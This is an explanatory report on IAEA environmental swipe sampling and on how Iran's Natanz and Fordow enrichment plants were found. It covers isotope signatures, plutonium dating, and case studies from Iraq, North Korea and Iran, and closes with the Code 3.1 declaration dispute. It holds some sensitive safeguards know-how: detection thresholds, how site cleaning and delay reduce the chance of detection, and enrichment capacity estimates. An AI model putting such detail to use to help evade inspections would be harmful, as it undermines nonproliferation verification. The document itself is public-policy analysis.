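| Uranium-235 above 0.7% | Enrichment, and how far it went |
| Uranium-235 below 0.7% | Tails from an enrichment plant; a share close to zero points to electromagnetic separation |
| Uranium-236 present | Some of the uranium has been in a reactor |
| Plutonium-240 relative to plutonium-239 | How long the fuel stayed in the reactor |
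| Americium-241 relative to plutonium | Time since someone last purified the plutonium |
| Cerium-144 or europium-154 relative to caesium-137 | Time since the fuel left the reactor |
| Fluorine relative to uranium | Whether the uranium was in a fluoride such as UF6 |

Plutonium dating works because reactor plutonium always contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock restarts at zero. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time *t* in years since the last purification is

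$$t \approx \frac{1}{0.047}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{R}{1.03}\right)$$

*R* is about 0.05 for plutonium purified one year before the measurement, 0.10 for two years and 0.16 for three. These values differ enough for analysts to separate batches purified in successive years.

Uranium is much harder to date, so inspectors who find uranium dust can usually tell what it is but not when it was made. The most useful method measures how much thorium-230 has formed from the decay of uranium-234, which has a half-life of about 245,000 years. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, only about 40 atoms of thorium-230 form in the particle in 20 years, and an instrument detects only a small share of them. In weapons-grade uranium, which has far more uranium-234, about 7,000 form. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness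 and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) still lists dating uranium particles as a capability that laboratories are developing.

The number of atoms counted also limits precision. The random error in a count of *N* atoms is about 1/√*N* of the total, so 400 atoms of uranium-235 give an error of 5% and 10,000 give 1%. Depleted uranium contains the fewest uranium-235 atoms, so its measurements have the largest error.

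### Reading one set of particles

Suppose a plant has declared that it enriches natural uranium to no more than 5%. Inspectors swipe the hall, and the laboratory reports these invented results for 285 particles:

| Particles | Uranium-235 | Uranium-236 | First reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.70–0.74% | None found | Feed |
| 55 | 0.3–0.5% | None found | Tails |
| 80 | 1–5% | None found | Product, and gas from the stages on the way to it |
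| 9 | 19–20% | Present | Does not fit the declaration |
| 1 | 62% | Too few atoms to tell | None yet |

The first 275 particles match the declaration. The nine at 19–20% do not, but the plant may not have made them. They contain uranium-236, which enrichment cannot create and the plant's own uranium lacks. Either the operator also enriched uranium that had been in a reactor, or the dust came from somewhere else, perhaps on a second-hand machine. An analyst would check which cloths held the nine particles. If they all came from one machine, they probably arrived with it. If they were spread across the hall, that would suggest the work took place there.

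The particle enriched to 62% is alarming, but it is weak evidence. In the IAEA's *Keys to the Nuclear File* (2002), Donohue says that his laboratory bases no final conclusion on a single particle and would expect to find more than five if someone had worked with the material. The analyst would check the control swipe, ask the second laboratory what it found, measure a stored cloth and, if doubt remained, request new swipes.

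Bulk analysis would have missed this. If the particles had equal mass, their average enrichment would be about 2%, well below the declared limit.

### How many samples, and how fast

The IAEA began routine swipe sampling in January 1996, after trials at 12 nuclear facilities. It first recorded the normal mixture of particles at each enrichment plant and each set of hot cells (shielded rooms for handling very radioactive material), so that it could recognise later changes. By mid-2001 it had about 2,000 samples from 104 facilities (Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*).

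In 2021, the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* reported a total of around 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries, with an average of over 400 analysed a year. At 400 a year, 25 years of sampling would give only 10,000, so the total may be based on a different way of counting. *Evaluating environmental sampling data for Safeguards* (Schoeppner, Dabbs and colleagues, 2023) reports that the yearly number has kept growing. At the 2021 rate of about 470 a year, the total would now be above 17,000.

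A network of laboratories shares the work. Wagman reports in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* that outside laboratories analysed about 80% of the samples in 2021. By August 2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission, some of which only measure larger samples of nuclear material.

According to Wagman, bulk analysis of one sample takes three to four weeks and particle analysis takes a few days, but shipping, screening, queues and cross-checks add to both. When inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002, the IAEA gave their samples high priority but did not expect the first results until late January.

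Newer instruments may shorten the laboratory analysis. The Oak Ridge group feeds particles one at a time into a very hot gas that breaks them into ions, and measures thousands of particles within minutes. The method reliably distinguishes particles only if their isotope ratios differ by about a factor of ten, so it can separate natural from highly enriched uranium but not 4% enriched uranium from 6%. The researchers propose using it to pick out particles for slower measurement. They also want more reference particles of known composition for calibration, because only two certified types exist.

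### Iraq, 1991

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it all in place. Their task was to check that the material was still there, but Iraq did most of its secret work without it. They could not enter the other buildings on the site, some of which housed parts of the weapons programme. American intelligence also did not understand the purpose of Iraq's main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, before the Gulf War.

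After the war the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. Iraq at first denied having an enrichment programme, and its personnel moved equipment between sites to hide it. A defector described the programme to American officials, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying the large magnets away.

Conventional checks were impossible at one bombed facility, so inspectors wiped the wreckage with cotton cloths and used the dust to work out what the equipment had done. *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016) reports that they found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. Some particles held almost no uranium-235, which only electromagnetic separation could explain. That process uses a magnetic field to bend a beam of uranium ions, and the lighter ions follow a tighter curve, so one pass separates the isotopes almost completely. Centrifuge operators have no reason to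 strip their tails nearly to zero, because each further step takes more work than the uranium is worth.

Analysts had not looked for electromagnetic separation, partly because nobody was known to be using it any more. Iraq admitted the programme in July 1991. Other samples showed that Iraq had also made very small amounts of plutonium and used uranium from three ores, including uranium that it extracted at a phosphate plant. Inspectors continued sampling until 1998 to check Iraq's final account.

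### North Korea, 1992

North Korea declared its nuclear facilities in 1992, including the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. It said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors wiped the equipment in North Korea's plant, and laboratories dated the plutonium they collected by measuring how much americium had built up in it. The particles had at least three different ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium's isotopes also did not match those in the waste that North Korea said came from the same operation, so the two had not come from one batch of fuel.

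North Korea stood by its declaration. US satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for reprocessing waste, which would have contained evidence of how much fuel the plant had treated. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

The dust had shown that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. The ages and isotopes would have looked much the same for 200 grams as for several kilograms, and the highest American estimates were enough for one or two bombs. The waste stores might have shown the amount.

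### Natanz and Kalaye, 2003

In early 2003, after an exiled opposition group revealed the Natanz site, inspectors took baseline samples at its pilot enrichment plant. Iran had not yet fed any uranium into the centrifuges there, but the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium.

Iran had told the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges without foreign help, but it now said that the particles had come with parts bought abroad through middlemen. It also said that it had made centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, but had never used nuclear material there. Iran refused to let inspectors take samples at the workshop until August 2003, and by then workers had substantially rebuilt the premises. The samples still contained both low and highly enriched uranium. That October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with UF6 at Kalaye in 1999 and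 2002.

The highly enriched particles, some at about 36% and others at about 54%, remained a worry because they could also have come from a secret plant. In 2005 Pakistan supplied centrifuge components for comparison. The IAEA concluded that the results, on balance, supported Iran's account that most of the highly enriched uranium came from abroad.

The most alarming particles at Kalaye turned out to be mostly contamination from second-hand equipment, but the investigation they prompted revealed undeclared tests and a foreign supplier. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement.

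### Iran's undeclared locations, 2019 to 2025

In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran kept a secret nuclear store at a carpet-cleaning plant in Turquzabad, near Tehran. Iran denied it (Fortune, 2025). Satellite images from early November 2018 onwards show workers scraping and landscaping the ground. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and later asked about three other places. Iran at first refused access to two of them, Varamin and a site known as Marivan, but admitted inspectors in 2020.

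The February report in which the agency set out the evidence, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and Iran's own replies give this picture:

| Location | What inspectors found | Iran's account | Status in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Processed natural uranium, low enriched uranium with some uranium-236, slightly depleted uranium | An ordinary industrial store; more recently, sabotage | Open |
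| Varamin | Particles consistent with converting uranium | A sodium sulphate works; more recently, sabotage | Open |
| Marivan | Depleted uranium | A former mine, later used to destroy old munitions | "No longer outstanding" since 2023 |
| Lavisan-Shian | No new samples, because Iran had razed the site in 2003 and 2004 | Land cleared for a road | "No longer outstanding" since 2022 |

The IAEA concluded that Varamin had been a pilot plant for milling and converting uranium between 1999 and 2003, and that containers from it later went to Turquzabad. Iran International reports that the plant's contents included heavily contaminated UF6 cylinders. But Varamin never enriched uranium, so some of the enriched and depleted particles found at Turquzabad must have come from another place. The agency also found particles with the same signature at Turquzabad and at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in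 Tehran, where the nuclear material accounts for old uranium metal experiments do not balance.

In May 2025 the IAEA linked the sites in a longer report. It concluded that three of them belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Iran kept material or contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, and nobody outside Iran knows where it is now. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025) stresses that "no longer outstanding" does not mean "resolved". For example, the agency closed the question of Lavisan-Shian because it had no prospect of learning more, though it still believes that Iran processed undeclared uranium metal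 there.

In its reply, circulated by the IAEA as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran dismisses much of the case as forged documents from Israel. It cannot call the particles forgeries, because inspectors collected them, so it attributes them to sabotage and promises further evidence. Contamination from Iran's own past work is a much simpler explanation, although dust alone cannot rule out sabotage because a particle does not show who left it. A saboteur would have had to plant several kinds of uranium at two sites, including some that matched a laboratory's old waste, and Iran had altered both sites before inspectors arrived.

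On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors again found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The resolution, which has the same title as the February report (2025), cites the unexplained particles.

### Fordow, 2023

In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow, Iran's declared underground enrichment plant, found that operators had changed the connections between two cascades without telling the IAEA. The inspectors took swipe samples, and the laboratory found uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60%.

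Iran said that enrichment had briefly overshot while it was starting up cascades or changing cylinders. This can happen because uranium-235 accumulates at the top of a cascade if operators feed in gas but draw off little product. At 60% enrichment there are 1.5 atoms of uranium-235 for every atom of uranium-238, and at 83.7% there are about 5.1. If each stage raises this ratio by a factor of 1.5, the overshoot corresponds to about three extra stages.

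The particles fitted this account and a deliberate test equally well, and inspectors could not tell from them how much material had reached that level. A particle weighs a few trillionths of a gram, and one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium would make more than five thousand trillion of them. Inspectors had to check the plant's inventory and records to determine the amount. They found no sign that Iran had collected uranium above 60%, and by mid-2023 the IAEA had closed the case, as World Israel News' *IAEA closes two probes into Iran nuclear program* reports.

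### Contamination and cleaning

The five-particle rule works well against stray dust if the particles land independently. At an average of one stray particle for every two cloths, more than five would turn up on about one cloth in 70,000. At an average of two per cloth, it would happen on one in 60, which is why the clean rooms and control swipes matter. But particles often arrive together. One dirty centrifuge part can shed hundreds, as at Natanz, and counting them then can't show whether they came from imported equipment or from work done at the site. Inspectors can tell only from the particles' composition and position, and from a comparison with the supplier's equipment.

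Cleaning makes inspectors more likely to miss real work. If an activity leaves an average of ten particles on a cloth, the analyst sees more than five about 93% of the time. If workers remove nine-tenths of the dust, the average falls to one particle, and the chance of seeing more than five falls to less than one in a thousand. Inspectors can partly make up for this by wiping more places, especially cracks and corners that are hard to clean.

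Cleaning a site has failed to remove all the evidence several times. Iran rebuilt Kalaye, scraped the ground at Turquzabad and demolished most of Varamin sixteen years before inspectors swiped it, yet inspectors found uranium at all three. At Lavisan-Shian, Iran removed so much that the IAEA saw no point in sampling again. These cases probably make cleaning look less effective than it is, because a perfectly cleaned site that nobody had other reasons to suspect would never appear in the record. However, heavy cleaning can itself raise suspicion, because bulldozers can be visible in satellite images.

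### Delay and refusal

Dust lasts for decades, but sampling it can give warning too late. A swipe result takes weeks at best, longer than a well-prepared state would need to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components. Five months passed between Netanyahu's speech and the sampling at Turquzabad, and the agency believes intact containers left the site during that time. At declared enrichment plants, inspectors can get faster results by measuring the enrichment of UF6 on site with a portable instrument, which avoids shipping samples abroad.

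A state can also keep inspectors out. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, which ended inspectors' right to take samples at places Iran had not declared. In September 2023 it barred several of the most experienced inspectors. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that a year later the IAEA had still not been able to inspect the sites affected by the war.

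### Why a swipe seldom comes first

In each of these cases, something else brought the inspectors to the building:

| Place | What brought inspectors there | What the dust added |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment sites | Defeat in war, a defector, intelligence | The method of enrichment |
| Yongbyon | North Korea's own declaration | More separations than declared |
| Natanz and Kalaye | An opposition group, followed by inspectors' questions | Foreign parts and undeclared tests |
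| Turquzabad, Varamin, Marivan | Intelligence, documents and satellite images | Undeclared uranium |
| Fordow in 2023 | Routine inspection of a declared plant | Enrichment above the declared level |

Swipe samples gave the first signs of undeclared activity at Yongbyon, Natanz and Fordow, but in each case the activity was connected with a plant that inspectors could already enter. Particles found at Turquzabad also pointed to another source of enriched uranium, but did not show where it was.

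The small number of samples explains much of this. A country might have 100,000 buildings big enough for a small centrifuge hall. At 470 samples a year, and one sample per building, the IAEA would need more than 200 years to check them all, even if it did nothing else and the government let it in everywhere. Once other evidence has cut the list to five buildings, one visit to each could be enough to establish whether any of them contains a centrifuge hall.

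Iran's newest suspected plant shows how much dust sampling depends on inspectors first getting to the site. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA knows of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, but not exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency's laboratories could probably determine within weeks whether it does, once inspectors had located the plant and Iran had let them in.

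## How Natanz and Fordow were found

Officials, exiles, inspectors and image analysts have said enough in public for outsiders to reconstruct how searchers found Iran's two main enrichment plants, at Natanz and at Fordow, near Qom. Their accounts differ on who found Natanz, and on when and why Iran began Fordow.

Anyone can check the parts of this story that rest on published documents, satellite images, inspections or statements by named people. Other parts come from anonymous officials or from a party with a stake in the outcome. The timelines below show which parts are which.

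### Natanz, 2000 to 2003

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, made Natanz public at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002. Its US representative, Alireza Jafarzadeh, said a secret nuclear site lay beside the old road from Kashan to Natanz, about 40 km south-east of Kashan (*Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, 2002). He said that Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation was disguising it as a desert-reclamation project, and that two construction firms had started work two years earlier and would finish the buildings within three months. He gave the Tehran address of a front company, "Kala-Electric", and described a dispute with the local governor's office, which the builders had not informed about the project. He also revealed a plant near Arak for making heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural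 uranium.

In December Mark Hibbs, a reporter for the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*, wrote that US analysts had known about Natanz for longer. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms-control analyst, quotes the article in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006). Unnamed "Western officials" told Hibbs that the analysts had spent about a year firming up their suspicion of an enrichment plant, using high-resolution reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases. About six months before the article appeared, the IAEA received the site's exact coordinates, and a handful of its staff began to study commercial satellite photographs.

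Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, described the agency's dealings with Iran in *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About August 2000 | Construction begins | The NCRI's word only |
| By late 2001 | US analysts suspect an enrichment plant | Hibbs's unnamed officials |
| Mid-2002 | The IAEA receives the coordinates | Hibbs's unnamed officials; an IAEA record gives a later date |
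| 14 August 2002 | The NCRI names the site | Documented |
| September 2002 | ElBaradei asks Iran about the site, and Iran agrees to a visit | Documented |
| December 2002 | A Washington institute publishes satellite images and identifies a probable centrifuge plant | Documented |
| 21–22 February 2003 | ElBaradei visits, and Iran declares a pilot plant and a main plant | Documented |

The US State Department also publicly described Natanz as a suspected enrichment plant in December 2002, according to the Acronym Institute. ElBaradei had planned to visit in October but did not get there until February 2003. By then workers had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in the pilot plant, and Iran expected to start testing single machines there in June. The main plant was to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges, with the first arriving in early 2005. The Arms Control Association,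 a Washington research group, reports that the IAEA had not realised how advanced the work was.

The visit also led Iran to admit that in 1991 it had imported 1,000 kg of UF6 and 800 kg of other uranium compounds without telling the IAEA. The UF6 contained only about a tenth of the natural uranium needed for one significant quantity, but it was ample for testing centrifuges. Iran said it had run no such tests and had developed its centrifuges through modelling and simulation. When inspectors noticed that one cylinder was lighter than declared, Iran blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kg. Iran's account of its centrifuge work was discredited only after inspectors took swipe samples at the Kalaye workshop later that year.

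### Who found Natanz

One account credits the NCRI with the discovery, another credits US intelligence, and a third credits Israeli intelligence working through the NCRI. Much of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish who found the site from who made it public.

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) was the first to name Natanz in public. Its *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (December 2002) claimed that both sites it described had been secret until the NCRI's press conference. The NCRI's August 2002 statement contains details that no satellite could have supplied, such as which officials had visited and which firms were building. Somebody with access to the project, or to people around it, must have provided them. The most important detail was probably the name of the Kalaye Electric Company. In February 2003 the IAEA raised published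 information about the company with Iran, which led to swipe sampling at its workshop.

But the group was wrong about what Iran was building. Jafarzadeh's text never mentions enrichment or centrifuges, and Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the NCRI described Natanz as a nuclear fuel production plant with a research laboratory. Enrichment is one step in making reactor fuel, so the description was not absurd, but it left out the enrichment that made Natanz alarming. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) credits Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security with being the first to publicly identify the site as a centrifuge plant, in December 2002.

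Lewis argues that US intelligence found Natanz first and that someone then leaked it to the NCRI. The evidence for an earlier American discovery is fairly good. Hibbs's report supports it, and Lewis says that ElBaradei confirmed to the Associated Press the date of the IAEA's briefing. In 2004 George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said the claim that Natanz had surprised his agencies was "flat wrong". Lewis also cites the journalist Ron Suskind's account that US intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the Khan network, in the 1990s. An informant among the suppliers could have told analysts that Iran was buying centrifuge technology, giving them a reason to look for the plant.

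Lewis offers no direct evidence of a leak. He treats the NCRI's mistake about the site's purpose as a sign that it was passing on second-hand information, but a local informant would explain the mistake at least as well. American officials leaking the location would have known that the plant was for enrichment and had good reason to say so, while a builder or a clerk in the governor's office probably would not have known.

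The case that Israel was the source is the weakest. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* says it is "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence passed the evidence to the NCRI, without saying who believes this or why. The account is possible, since Israel could have had informants able to supply the NCRI's local details, but it gives no details that can be checked.

According to the IAEA's record, ElBaradei told the Board of Governors in March 2003 that the secretariat had learned of the information in September 2002, which is hard to reconcile with the American account. A Reuters report also describes the agency as unaware when the NCRI spoke. Hibbs's officials may have dated the briefing too early. Or ElBaradei may have given the date when he could first raise the matter openly, since a government that shares intelligence in confidence usually expects the agency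 to protect it. Nobody has published the briefing, so the conflict remains unresolved.

Most likely, US analysts already suspected Natanz when the NCRI became the first to expose it. No published evidence identifies the NCRI's source. The press conference still mattered because it gave the agency public information it could raise with Iran without revealing any government's secrets. When ElBaradei questioned Iran in September 2002, he asked about the August media reports.

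### Fordow, 2002 to 2009

After Natanz was exposed, US officials expected Iran to build another secret enrichment plant. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), one official explained that inspectors would notice if Iran made weapons-grade uranium at Natanz, and that expelling them would reveal its intentions. US intelligence agencies had therefore been looking for a second secret plant for several years.

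Accounts differ on what drew intelligence agencies to the mountain at Fordow, about 20 km north of Qom. Leon Panetta, director of the CIA from February 2009, is the only named official to have described the discovery in any detail. According to the World Jewish Congress's summary of his interview with *Time*, he said the CIA noticed unusual activity at the mountain in 2006. Unnamed officials told the Guardian, in a report the Deccan Herald reprinted as *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, that analysts first noticed an anti-aircraft battery at the foot of the mountain. The analysts wondered what the missiles were protecting, and satellite images then showed extensive digging. A senior intelligence official who spoke to Fox News described several streams of intelligence and also stressed the digging.

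In December 2005 the NCRI had also publicly named four tunnel complexes that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme, one of them near Qom, according to Global Issues' *Iran Uses Fear of Covert Nuclear Sites to Deter Attack* (2010). Systematic satellite monitoring of the site began the next year. The NCRI's claim may have prompted this, but no official has said so.

The tunnels alone could not show that Iran was building an enrichment plant. Paul Brannan, an image analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security, said that the Iranian military had hundreds of similar sites (Global Issues, *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit*, 2009). The mountain was one of several suspect places, and a British official compared watching it to a stake-out. After Leon Panetta became CIA director, the agency and British and French intelligence spent months trying to learn more, including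 through covert operations that he would not describe. The US government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* says that it had "high confidence" that the site was an enrichment plant only in 2009, when Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges.

Images probably did not supply the decisive evidence about Fordow. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2009) reports that several governments had given it extensive details of the plant's design, and that these matched what inspectors later saw. Satellites cannot photograph the planned layout of a hall inside a mountain, so someone must have obtained plans, intercepted messages or found an informant who knew the layout.

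| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | Construction at the site, including two covered tunnel entrances | Satellite images |
| December 2005 | The NCRI names a tunnel complex near Qom | Gareth Porter's report of its press conference |
| 2006 | The CIA notices unusual activity | Panetta, on the record |
| June 2006 to June 2007 | Work on the enrichment plant becomes visible | Satellite images |
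| Second half of 2007 | Construction begins, according to Iran | Iran's word; satellite images contradict it |
| Early 2009 | US agencies become confident that it is an enrichment plant | Official US statement, without published evidence |
| 21 September 2009 | Iran tells the IAEA in a letter that it is building a second enrichment plant | Documented |
| 24 September 2009 | US, British and French intelligence services brief the IAEA in Vienna | Unnamed officials |
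| 25 September 2009 | The leaders of the three countries announce the discovery | Documented |
| 26–27 October 2009 | Inspectors examine the plant | Documented |

Unnamed officials said the US government had followed the plant for several years, and a State Department spokesman, Ian Kelley, said the same on the record on 25 September (US State Department, *Remarks by Department Spokesperson Ian Kelley on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). The details of how the agencies followed it come almost entirely from officials who would not be named.

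Iran gave few details in its letter. It said that it had decided to build a new pilot plant for enrichment up to 5%, that the infrastructure was in place and that more information would follow "in an appropriate and due time", as the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports. In early October Iran agreed to an inspection.

### What the inspectors found

Inspectors had access to the whole plant. They found mounting pads, pipes and electrical cabinets for sixteen cascades, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, but no centrifuges. Little of the equipment was connected. A separate utilities building held transformers, along with water chillers of the kind that carry a centrifuge hall's heat outdoors.

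Some September accounts had made the plant sound closer to completion. Fox News described "a cluster of 3,000 connected centrifuges" only months from being finished. At the White House briefing, an official thought Iran needed at least a few months to install all the machines, while the US government, in its Q&A, expected no enrichment before 2010. Iran told the agency it planned to start in 2011. Iran is unlikely to have removed machines in the month before the inspection, because the pipes were unconnected.

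US officials said 3,000 centrifuges were too few to fuel a power reactor but enough for a bomb or two a year. The IAEA's figures for Natanz allow a rough check of the bomb estimate. Between November 2008 and October 2009, about 4,000 machines there turned 10,395 kg of UF6 into 924 kg of low enriched UF6. If that product averaged 3.5 to 4% uranium-235, the separative work formula gives roughly 0.6 to 0.75 SWU per machine a year. At that rate, 3,000 machines would supply 1,700 to 2,300 SWU a year, between a third and a half of the amount needed to make one significant quantity from natural uranium.

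Fordow could have enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year only with better machines or by starting with low enriched uranium, for which most of the enrichment work is already done. Iran's known stock of low enriched uranium was at Natanz, under inspection. Fordow would therefore have been of little use for a secret bomb programme unless Iran had a hidden source of feed, had a second hidden plant, or stole from the Natanz stock, which inspectors would probably notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued that Fordow's capacity alone suited neither a commercial nor a military purpose, and inferred that Iran would want more such sites.

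### Iran's explanation and the date of the first digging

Iran told the IAEA that it was building Fordow so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. It said that military threats had led it to set up "contingency centers" for various organisations, and that Natanz was among the threatened targets. The Atomic Energy Organisation had therefore asked the Passive Defence Organisation, which protects important sites, for a backup site. According to Iran, the Atomic Energy Organisation received Fordow in the second half of 2007 and began building then. Its head, Ali Akbar Salehi, gave reporters the same reason for putting the plant inside a mountain beside a military site, according to China Daily's *Iran put nuclear site near base in case of attack* (2009).

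The motive is believable. Fordow would have had only about a twentieth of the machines planned for Natanz, making it a poor replacement for the finished plant, but it could have replaced three-quarters of the roughly 4,000 centrifuges Natanz was running in late 2009. The stated date is harder to accept, because Salehi himself had told reporters that his organisation took over the Fordow site, then a military ammunition dump, in 2008.

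Satellite images point to an earlier start at Fordow. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) compares commercial images of the site. An image from 10 June 2006 shows no construction, but one from mid-June 2007 shows so much building material near the tunnel entrances that work must have begun weeks or months earlier. The IAEA's commercial images showed work between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Brannan thought the older tunnels might have had another purpose before the Atomic Energy Organisation chose them from the many on Iranian bases.

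Documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 suggest why Iran dug the older tunnels at Fordow. According to a 2019 study of the files by the Institute for Science and International Security, reported by the Jerusalem Post, the site was originally the Al Ghadir project, a plant for making weapons-grade uranium under Amad, Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The institute found very strong evidence that the project existed by 2004 and signs that construction began as early as 2002.

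Iran calls Israel's documents forgeries, and outsiders have seen only what Israel chose to share. But the images offer independent support, showing digging from 2002 to 2004, little change until mid-2006 and then renewed work. US intelligence also believes that Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003. If a bomb project stopped and a civilian agency later took over the tunnels, that would fit everything except the date Iran gave. Iran's statement that the Atomic Energy Organisation received the site later may be true, but it leaves out who had the site before and why.

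### When a state must declare a new plant

Whether Iran broke its obligations depends on Code 3.1, a clause in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules that accompany its safeguards agreement. The agreement requires Iran to give the IAEA design information on a new facility "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced", and Code 3.1 sets the deadline. Until 1992 the standard text required the information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a government could build an entire enrichment plant in secret and announce it six months before it started operating.

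In 1992 the Board of Governors asked states to accept a stricter version, modified Code 3.1. It requires a state to send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises construction, and to add detail as the design develops. Iran kept the old text until 26 February 2003, days after ElBaradei's visit to Natanz.

Building Natanz in secret was therefore not in itself a clear violation. Iran planned to start the pilot plant in June 2003, so the old deadline for sending design information fell in about December 2002, and Iran sent it only in May 2003. But when the IAEA listed Iran's failures that June, it cited the uranium imported in 1991 and the places where it had been handled, not the construction at Natanz.

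On 29 March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was going back to the old text. The dispute over Fordow turns on whether it could:

- In Iran's view the old rule applied. With the plant due to start in 2011, Salehi said that Iran need not have disclosed it for another year, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility*. On this reading, the September letter was an early courtesy.
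- The IAEA held that Iran could not change the rule alone and that modified Code 3.1 still bound it. Even if Iran decided on Fordow only in the second half of 2007, its silence until September 2009 was "inconsistent with its obligations". On this reading, the letter was about two years late.
- US officials added that construction had begun before March 2007, when Iran accepted the modified rule. If so, Iran had broken the rule even on its own reading.

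Gareth Porter, an American journalist who doubted much of the official story, argued in Iran's defence that the safeguards agreement forbids either side to modify the Subsidiary Arrangements alone but does not mention withdrawing from them, and that the law of treaties allows a state to withdraw from a separable provision under certain conditions. He also cited a March 2009 opinion by Johan Rautenbach, the IAEA's legal director, who found it difficult to conclude that following the older rule was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement.

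That opinion helps Iran less than Porter suggests, because Rautenbach also called the return to the old text inconsistent with Iran's obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements. The argument about withdrawal is also weak, because Iran did not withdraw from Code 3.1 but replaced its new wording with the old, which looks very much like a modification. Arms Control Wonk's *Modified Limited Hangout @ Qom, MNSR* (2009) claimed that nobody shared Iran's view of the law or believed its date for the start of construction.

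Commercial images alone cannot prove the American claim about construction, because they show only that work resumed between June 2006 and June 2007, a period that includes March 2007. The images, the IAEA's finding that work resumed in 2006, and the archive together make the claim probable. In practice the legal argument ended in 2010, when the UN Security Council decided in resolution 1929 that Iran must apply modified Code 3.1 (United Nations, 2011).

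The case showed the IAEA that without the early deadline, it has less time to plan inspections and less reason to believe that a state has no other plants under construction. Iran assured the agency that it had none. When the IAEA's Board pressed Iran to confirm this in November 2009, Iran responded within days by announcing plans for ten more enrichment sites.

### Porter's doubts about the American account

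More broadly, Porter complained that the press had accepted the US story on the word of anonymous officials. Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) notes that reports on why Iran had disclosed the plant relied entirely on the 25 September briefing. The transcript partly supports him, since officials repeatedly declined to say when construction had started, how they knew the site's purpose or how Iran had learned that they knew about it.

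Porter, in Common Dreams (2009), also pointed to the US National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, which judged that Iran had probably halted secret enrichment in 2003 and not resumed it by mid-2007. A source familiar with the full text told him that it did not refer to a second enrichment site. That is hard to reconcile with an official's claim at the briefing that the agencies had information about the plant's purpose "from the very beginning". It fits better with the US government's Q&A, according to which the agencies became confident only in 2009. They probably had an early suspicion that was too weak for the 2007 estimate, and the briefing made it sound firmer than it had been. The plant's existence is not in doubt, since Iran admitted it and inspectors visited the site.

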